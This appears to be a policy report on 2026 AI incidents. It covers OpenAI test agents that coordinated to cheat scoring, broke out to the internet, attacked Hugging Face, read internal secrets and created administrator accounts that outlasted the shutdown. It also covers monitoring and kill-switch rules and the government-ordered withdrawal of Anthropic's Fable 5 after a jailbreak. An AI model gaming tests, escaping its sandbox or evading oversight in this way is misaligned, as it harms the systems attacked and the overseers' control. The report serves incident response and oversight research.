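*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the only outside investigation, examined what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's response. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, a period that OpenAI had chosen, according to the report. The agents worked together for days to get the test's scoring system to accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

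Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, which makes their account of the agents more credible. But their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the events of 19 July. Almost all the times in the table come from OpenAI, whose performance they measure. OpenAI probably didn't invent them to look good, since several are embarrassing, but no independent party has published a check of them.

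### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came about 276 hours later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that. Under the exposure calculation used earlier, detection took 98 per cent of the time before the first stop.

OpenAI had received three warnings before the break-in, so the problem was not simply a lack of alarms. A team had seen forbidden behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert as intended, and staff traced it to the right test. OpenAI began the shutdown that ended the incident 22 days later, and most of that delay came from judging the cause and deciding what to do.

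OpenAI has not published its staff's reasons for letting the run continue on 27 June, so we can only guess at them, but the decision is understandable. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity during the test could easily look like normal test activity. An on-call engineer might also hesitate to stop an expensive run, knowing they would have to explain the mistake to colleagues if they were wrong.

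On 5 July, responders took the compromised service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness. OpenAI reported the weakness to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests the next day. Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet. This closely matches Gruetzemacher's warning about restoring service while the threat remains. The responders had repaired a flaw in the software, but the models still tended to look for a way out when they could not solve a task.

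Some people at OpenAI already had the missing information. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May knew part of it, and the on-call staff on 27 June had connected the activity to the message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. The reports did not reach the people deciding whether to restart, so better detection would not have solved the problem.

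OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much blame it deserves for not responding earlier. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter post that they "should have".

Stopping the run on 27 June would have given staff two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face to find out what the agents had been doing. But it might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have restarted the run with the same weaknesses a few days later, as it did in July.

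### Who stopped the agents, and how long it took

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, two days after detecting the intruders and with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI alerted the company on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. OpenAI had full control of the model and could have stopped it at the source, but did not know that its model was the attacker.

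Hugging Face could protect its own servers by removing the agents, but it couldn't switch them off. They kept running at OpenAI, and from 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's internal networks.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer, and neither company knew that they were both investigating the same incident. CISA's list of emergency contacts would not have helped, since each company already knew how to reach the other. They realized the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and compared evidence with Hugging Face's team. OpenAI told the public the next day.

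In the hours after the 19 July alert, agents gained further control of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, while responders investigated. At 17:34 an agent solved a challenge it had been given in the test. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later.

Stopping the runs did not remove everything the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, one of which still existed more than seven hours after the shutdown began. They also disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages and began rebuilding the compromised computer cluster.

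Confirmation took much longer. On 23 July staff reported that everything using the research model's family was off, but two days later OpenAI stopped training and use of the research model. Its report does not explain what was still running. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to say that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted the model. The next day staff found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

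Ten days passed between the alert and the last known shutdown, even though OpenAI was searching its own machines, with its leaders watching and outside experts helping. A version with little traffic is easy to overlook, and nothing suggests that this one did any harm. The search would have taken longer if there had been copies on other companies' cloud platforms. An up-to-date inventory of running models would probably save more time than a faster way to shut them down.

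### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI halted more than the test that had gone wrong. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

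The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used in the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

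The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had no part in the attack, but its abilities made a similar attack more dangerous. The company's statements do not show how long it would have paused for the break-in alone.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might be at that level. It continued some training and testing of Astra under its strictest security rules and kept much of the rest paused. This may comply with the framework, either because the new security rules count as the required safeguards or because the requirement doesn't apply to a model that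 only might be Critical. OpenAI wrote the requirement, judges whether it applies and has announced that it will rewrite it, so outsiders have little basis for holding the company to it.

Pausing research is an easier decision than withdrawing a product, because no customer loses service. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and it was still selling GPT-5.6 when it published the report.

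OpenAI justifies leaving the model on sale by arguing that customers use it with safeguards that the test lacked. In experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This evidence is relevant, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

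### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

After the incident, OpenAI began requiring AI monitors to examine the reasoning and actions of its most capable models whenever those models use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it summons safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

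If both limits hold, the pause comes within an hour of the monitor's finding. On 19 July the first stop came more than five and a half hours after the alert, and the agents read the 956 secrets during that time. Under the new rule, an engineer on duty who pauses a run because the half hour has expired is also following instructions and does not have to defend a personal judgement.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had never seen, and Anthropic's results suggest that the answer might then be quite different.

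The alert of 27 June also shows how staff could follow the new rule and still repeat the old mistake. They had correctly traced the activity to an approved test of hacking ability. Under the new rule, staff in the same position might call the alert a false alarm for that reason and let the run continue. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. With such a list, staff would decide whether to escalate based on what the agents had done, even if the agents were taking an approved hacking test.

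Whether a company keeps the rule will depend largely on the number of false alarms. Suppose it runs two million tasks a week and its monitor wrongly summons staff for one in 100,000. The team then gets 20 false alarms a week, or about three a day, which it can handle. At one in 10,000, it gets 200 a week. If each takes the full half hour, the team spends 100 of the week's 168 hours on them, and someone will soon propose raising the threshold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring already adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it covers.

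The rule still depends on people responding. OpenAI is building a system to end tests automatically if nobody does, and it eventually wants to shut down tests with severe problems without any human involvement. It is also building a tool that can stop all tests of a given type at once. It plans to settle who may pause work, who must be told and who may approve a restart, and having that last point settled would have been valuable on 7 July.

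OpenAI's technical report lists four changes to incident response, none of which is a drill, but the new rule would be easy to rehearse. Organisers could send the on-call team an alert from a hacking test in which a simulated agent has crossed one of the listed boundaries, and see whether anyone pauses the run within half an hour. They could then ask the same team to approve a restart while a colleague in another department holds a report that should stop it.

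For a deployed model, the company would also have to decide how much to pause. In research, "the relevant activity" is usually a test or a training run, but with a public model it could be one conversation, one customer or the whole service. According to Axios, the business software company Salesforce sells a tool, Agent Kill Switch, that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. A developer could write similar levels into its own rule, but it would still have to decide in advance whether an engineer on call overnight may turn off a model for every customer.

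## The US government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because of a US government order, three days after releasing them. OpenAI, by contrast, could stop its research model the following month without cutting off any customers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time Washington had used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Officials in the government exercises only had to recommend a restriction, but in June they had to get a real company to carry one out, without a rehearsal.

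### A warning from an investor

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access so they can find and fix software flaws.

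Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

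Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon made its calls on Thursday night and that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. The government therefore received its warning about two and a half days after the release. The warning came from outside both the developer and the government, and partly by luck. CISA had published its playbook for reporting AI vulnerabilities 17 months earlier, and Amazon's cloud division had attended the first of the exercises that informed it, but Jassy took the finding to the Treasury. A university researcher with the same finding but without a chief executive's access might have waited weeks for a reply.

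The officials who heard the warning already distrusted Anthropic. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military uses. A couple of weeks before the Fable release, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, the administration threatened export controls because an organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials therefore had export controls in mind before Jassy called, and a government that had not already considered them would probably have taken longer to act.

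### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the minute the order arrived. Most of the later times come from status notices, which online services post when something stops working. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records Anthropic's own notice, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) records Amazon's. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) covers Notion, which had built Fable into its workplace software.

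| Eastern Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon warns senior officials | Unnamed sources, to Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An official, to Axios; Anthropic's side disputes this |
| 1 p.m. | Government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
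| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts notice that it has suspended access | IsDown |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | Pingoru |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable | Axios |
| 11:04 p.m., if logged in UTC | Notion reports that it has disabled Fable | Pulsetic |
| 26 June | Government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos again | Anthropic |
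| 30 June | Government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable returns worldwide | Anthropic |

If Amazon made its first call between 6 and 11 p.m. on Thursday, the government had known for 14 to 19 hours when it issued the 1 p.m. demand. The letter came 4 hours and 21 minutes later, and users lost Fable about 4 hours and 40 minutes after that. Warning to shutdown took 23 to 28 hours. About four-fifths of that time passed before anyone ordered Anthropic in writing to do anything, so the decision took much longer than the shutdown, as in the invented case used earlier to calculate exposure.

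Anthropic removed a model from worldwide use within five hours of a written order, on a Friday evening. That is an upper limit on how long the engineering took, because it includes the time for lawyers to read the letter, managers to work out how to comply and someone to write a public statement. The engineering may have taken minutes. No exercise has produced a comparable figure.

Amazon's notice came 36 minutes after Anthropic's. It confirms that Anthropic had to ask Amazon to cut off the copies on Amazon's cloud platform, but nobody has published the time of that request. Google and Microsoft also offered Fable to their cloud customers. The notices don't state when every copy was off, so they don't show how long it took to confirm the shutdown.

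Status pages are poor evidence for that, as a later notice shows. Netlify, a web hosting company, reported at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday that its customers' requests to Fable were failing. According to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, but Fable stayed off everywhere for another two weeks.

### Two accounts of the calls

Both sides agree that the government wanted the models withdrawn on Friday afternoon and that Anthropic had not withdrawn them when the letter arrived. They disagree about when the conversation began, what officials asked for and how much they disclosed.

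An administration official told Axios that officials had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull Fable. But a source on the company's side said the government first called at 1 p.m. and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable such a threat.

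The two versions may partly describe the same afternoon. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, and calls continued during that time. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while the department was drawing up the letter. So officials could truthfully say that they had spent hours on the problem with Anthropic, but not that those hours were early on Friday if the first call came at 1 p.m. Phone records would show when the first call took place.

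David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The Anthropic source described only a deadline for taking both models down. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had at first refused to do anything because it didn't think the issue was real, while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve it. The choice Sacks describes was narrower in practice, because 90 minutes is very little time to train and test a new safeguard.

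Anthropic said that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Amazon had also told Anthropic about its finding directly. Anthropic therefore probably had Amazon's finding on Friday, but could not be sure that it was the government's whole concern.

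According to Nolan, the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the method Amazon found. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. If officials believed this and did not mention it, the company's experts spent the afternoon assessing a less serious danger than the one that had alarmed the government.

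The accounts also differ on whether the government had approved the release beforehand. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable. A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected. Officials may not consider their silence after a notice to be approval.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, thinks the danger was not real but argues that when officials would not change their position, Anthropic should still have taken Fable down and continued the argument afterwards. This would have set a useful precedent for a day when the danger is real. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order. But a company that recalls a popular product after an unexplained phone call gives officials a power that leaves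 no written record and that courts cannot easily review. Anthropic could have offered to suspend Fable for 48 hours if the government shared its evidence. Customers might then have lost access for a weekend instead of 18 days, though Anthropic had no way to know on Friday afternoon how long the alternative would last. Thezvi guesses that officials never stated the threat plainly, and that Anthropic would have complied if they had.

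### A licence requirement used as a recall

The order was an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau can use such a letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies as soon as the company is told, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

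The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The order also applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals, but people on temporary work visas do. Some of Anthropic's own staff also counted as foreign nationals.

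It is doubtful whether the law covers this. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. One provision cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter barred foreigners of every nationality.

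Commerce could reply that access does leak the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts software in the form computers run, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled information. But Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the controls already covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

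These doubts did not slow the shutdown. A company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before contesting an order, so the letter was a fast way to contain a model. Such a letter would be less reliable against a developer willing to keep its model online while asking a court to suspend the order. The letter was also hard to reconcile with the executive order on AI that the president had signed ten days earlier. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) observes that the executive order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

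### The restriction on paper and the one Anthropic could carry out

The order's terms allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic suspended access for everyone because, it says, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

A developer can usually estimate where a user is from the network address or payment card. That would have helped Anthropic identify users abroad, but it would not have distinguished a French student in Boston from an American one. Anthropic also could not see who reached Fable through another company's product. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality.

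Such a check would not have satisfied the letter even if Anthropic had had one. Suppose a model has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign nationals, and a document check wrongly passes one foreign national in 1,000. The check would still let in 60,000 foreign nationals, and the company would risk penalties for each of them. An order that demanded reasonable efforts by a set date would have allowed the company to use an imperfect check. A total ban that takes effect at once and carries criminal penalties pushes a company towards switching the model off for everyone.

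It isn't clear that officials wanted anything narrower than a full shutdown. According to Anthropic, they demanded at 1 p.m. that it take both models down. Thezvi argues that they then chose an export rule knowing it would have the same effect, which would mean they used an export power to get a recall. Alternatively, they may have wanted only to keep foreigners out and not asked whether Anthropic could do that, though an engineer could have told them quickly.

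Including Mythos in the order served neither purpose well. Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to organisations Anthropic had selected. The order deprived those organisations of a tool for protecting their own systems.

Two weeks later Commerce issued a restriction that Anthropic could carry out. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. A developer can apply such a list quickly because it already knows which accounts belong to which organisation and doesn't need to check anyone's nationality. If the first letter had included a list like this, the most trusted users could have kept access to Mythos throughout.

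The second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein had warned that export controls could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. During those two weeks, Anthropic's foreign staff could not legally work on the model without a licence, even though officials wanted the company to improve its safeguards.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Amazon told customers in its notice that they could keep using them "in full confidence". Many could switch to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. In that respect the shutdown was an easy test, and it provides little evidence about withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year.

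Notion's customers went without Fable for 18 days and 19 hours. Individual subscribers lost ten days of a 14-day promotion, which included the model in paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. When Fable returned, Anthropic included it in most paid plans for another week, with a limit on use.

The clearest harm was to people defending computer systems. Dozens of researchers and technology workers wrote in an open letter, which Sy and Hudgins quoted on PBS, that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Allied countries lost access too. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. But nobody seems to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired because of the shutdown, so how much it harmed security is unknown.

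Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the order by saying that others can unplug infrastructure they control, Nolan reports. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare cites this and similar announcements as evidence of lost trust that will be hard to repair. Advertising is weak evidence of what customers will do, but the same article says that the US defence contractor Palantir was urging customers around the world to use open-weight models. If many do, fewer of the models in use will be ones that a government can order a company to switch off.

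### Whether the danger justified the order

The government has published little of its case. Sacks said the method Amazon found enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House*, alarmed officials asked the NSA to help review the finding, and the agency replied that Fable's safeguards could be stripped away. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

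Officials had less than a day for any such evaluation. Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that people would find ways past Fable's safeguards, since every developer's safeguards have weaknesses. The important question was how much more an attacker could do with Fable than with other models, and the NSA's reported answer does not address it.

Anthropic says the results in Amazon's report involved routine defensive work, and that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable on Friday night could have switched to another model and done equally well, so the shutdown prevented almost nothing. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Amrith Ramkumar,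 who covered the dispute for the Wall Street Journal, told PBS that many security experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a skilled attacker with more time might have got further. An administration official gave Axios a reason to treat Fable differently, saying that other models did not reach the level of ability that Mythos had set. This argument is coherent, because the same small gap in the safeguards is more worrying when the model is more dangerous, even if nothing harmful has come through yet.

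The government's later conduct weakens the argument that any gap in the safeguards on a model this capable was intolerable in June. By July it had allowed Fable back with the same underlying model and a new safeguard against the reported method. Other ways past the safeguards must still have existed, because experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model has some and that nobody knows how to eliminate them.

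On the public evidence, the finding justified urgent checking and perhaps a pause of a day or two meanwhile, but not withdrawing both models for more than two weeks. That judgement could change if the government published evidence that a Chinese-linked group had used the method. Thezvi warns that a developer will probably one day insist that a model is safe and be badly wrong.

### The terms of return

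Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* reports that their talks ended on Monday with the controls still in place. Mythos partially returned 11 days later. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". In export law, diversion risk is the risk that something ends up with the wrong people. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick also spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

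The technical change was an additional classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the method Amazon reported in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, their view is hard to reconcile with the government's finding that the old safeguards were too weak to leave in service.

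This classifier is a deployment correction, much narrower than a shutdown. Anthropic might have been able to use a cruder version on 12 June, blocking all security-related requests to Fable while it built something better. That would have inconvenienced programmers but let everyone else keep using the model. Neither side's account mentions this option.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will also work with the government and other companies on a voluntary industry standard. These promises should help officials judge the next warning, but they do not specify who may order a shutdown, how much evidence that person needs, or how a company should carry out a partial restriction.

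With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores four things:

- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a real attack
- how easily other people could obtain it

Such a scale could become an escalation threshold, but the two sides would have scored Amazon's finding differently. Anthropic would have scored it low on the first item because weaker models could do the same work, while Sacks was talking about a cyberweapon. An independent team could have tested that disagreement by giving the same tasks to a few public models, perhaps overnight between Amazon's call and the 1 p.m. demand. Anthropic promises to respond immediately to the worst cases "upon confirmation of severity" but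 does not say who would confirm it, and that uncertainty was much of the problem on 12 June.

The government kept its influence after the controls ended. In late June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have Mythos 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they bypass the executive order's voluntary process. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Rozenshtein and Anthropic both want a process set out in law.

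Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public warns investors that the government could take similar action in future, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (October 2026). Other developers have seen what followed when Anthropic asked for more details, so the next company to receive such a call will probably switch its model off sooner, even if the evidence is no better.

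## What nuclear and pandemic exercises show about the value of rehearsal

Nobody had rehearsed the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Records from two other fields help to check whether practice would have made it go better. US nuclear plants have had to hold emergency exercises since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Britain and the United States held large pandemic exercises in the years before Covid-19.

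### Compulsory exercises at nuclear plants

At Three Mile Island a reactor core partly melted, and for several days officials gave residents conflicting advice about whether to leave. On 7 December 1979 President Carter put FEMA in charge of emergency planning outside the plants, according to OMB.report's *Annual Letter of Certification*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, oversees the operators' own emergency plans.

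Each nuclear operator must exercise its emergency plan every two years, and may combine this with a joint exercise with the surrounding authorities. The rule, quoted in the Federal Register (2005), requires exercises to test the timing and content of procedures, the emergency equipment, the communications networks and the public warning system, and to ensure that staff know their duties. The rules also adjust to the size of the hazard, and the emergency planning zone around a fuel factory or a reactor that doesn't generate power is set case by case, according to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

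State, tribal, county and local emergency agencies take part in nuclear plant exercises alongside the operator, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exercise Schedules*. The commission's headquarters and regional staff typically join four full-scale exercises a year. Some exercises also cover the contamination of food and water after a radiation release. Residents don't evacuate, and the control-room crew works on a simulator while the real reactor keeps running. The exercises therefore test decisions and communication, but they only partly test an evacuation.

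Nuclear plants have agreed escalation thresholds, which planners for AI still lack. These thresholds, called emergency action levels, are conditions such as a radiation reading or a loss of electrical power. A 2011 NRC rule requires operators to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of seeing that the plant has crossed one. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. An evaluator can score this part of an exercise by checking logged times against the two deadlines.

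FEMA grades the state and local authorities. The NRC grades the operator and then combines both sets of findings into an overall judgement. Under the agencies' agreement, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NRC can respond to poor preparedness with a notice of violation, a fine, an order or the shutdown of the reactor.

A failure counts as serious if it could affect public health and safety. FEMA's definitions in the eCFR, the government's online text of current federal regulations, provide for a "remedial exercise" to retest such failures. The state must change its plan or take other corrective measures and show FEMA's regional head that they worked. The regional head must then certify the correction, according to the rule on CustomsMobile. FEMA has generally allowed 120 days to correct a serious failure and let lesser ones wait until the next exercise. Under the NRC's rules, if the agency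 finds that the public would not be adequately protected and the faults remain after four months, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down.

In a hypothetical exercise, county officials decide to evacuate a town, but the warning goes out 50 minutes later and names the wrong district. FEMA records a serious failure. The county writes new message templates, retrains its staff and repeats that part of the exercise on day 90 in front of FEMA's evaluators. If the warning is wrong again and the county still hasn't fixed the problem a month later, the plant could lose permission to operate. Because the operator would suffer most from the county's mistake, it has a strong reason to help the county with training and equipment.

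The programme's success is hard to judge. FEMA wrote in the Federal Register (1998) that it confirmed each site's readiness primarily through the evaluated exercises themselves, and no US plant since Three Mile Island has had an accident that required a mass evacuation. The NRC also publishes a projected schedule of the exercises, so participants have plenty of time to prepare. The programme is good evidence that a regulator can make organisations practise and correct their faults, but weak evidence of how they would perform in an unexpected emergency.

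Regulators have also eased exercise requirements over time. The NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness* (1984) let state and local authorities take part less often. The NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) gave operators more flexibility in their training between the two-yearly exercises. The first version of a compulsory programme may well require more than the regulator later thinks necessary.

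### Two influenza exercises that began in the seventh week

Pandemic exercises allow a better test, because a real pandemic followed. Britain's Cygnus exercise took place more than three years before Covid-19 arrived, and the United States' Crimson Contagion ended about five months before. The figures below come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) report *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

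| | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2016, three days | 13–16 August 2019 |
| Participants | More than 950 people, from 13 government departments, the health services, eight local emergency partnerships and six prisons | 12 states, 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local health bodies, 15 tribal communities and more than 100 private organisations |
| Scenario | Influenza affecting up to half the population, with 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths | A new influenza virus from China, with a forecast of 110 million people ill and 586,000 dead in the US |
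| Starting point | Seventh week of the pandemic | 47 days after the first US case |
| Main finding | Plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic | The lead department lacked the powers, money and supplies to lead |

Cygnus centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis committee. Crimson Contagion was the last exercise in a series that began with two tabletop exercises and a seminar. More than 35 real operations centres opened for it, and a team of role-players stood in for absent organisations.

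Both exercises began when the virus was already widespread. This suited their purpose of finding out what happens when hospitals fill up, but it left out the period when a quick decision has the greatest effect. If cases double every four days, one case becomes more than 3,000 in 47 days. The Inquiry criticises Cygnus for giving participants no chance to practise stopping or slowing the virus at the start. It found that no exercise in any of the UK's four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or lockdown. The exercises on rogue AI agents also tended to begin after the agents had spread, so they probably missed the most useful decisions.

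### Crimson Contagion's findings came too late

Federal plans put HHS in charge of a pandemic, but HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay them, as FEMA can after a hurricane. Participants did not know whether the main federal disaster law covered a pandemic, and therefore whether FEMA's disaster fund would be available. HHS calculated that it would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as someone identified the virus. The United States also could not make enough masks, needles, vaccines or medicines, and would have to compete with other countries for imports.

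Other problems were smaller and easier to fix. HHS and FEMA used different information systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House, so nobody was sure which was official. States didn't know which channel to use to request supplies and questioned why the federal government turned some requests down. States also closed schools at different times, which confused the other participants.

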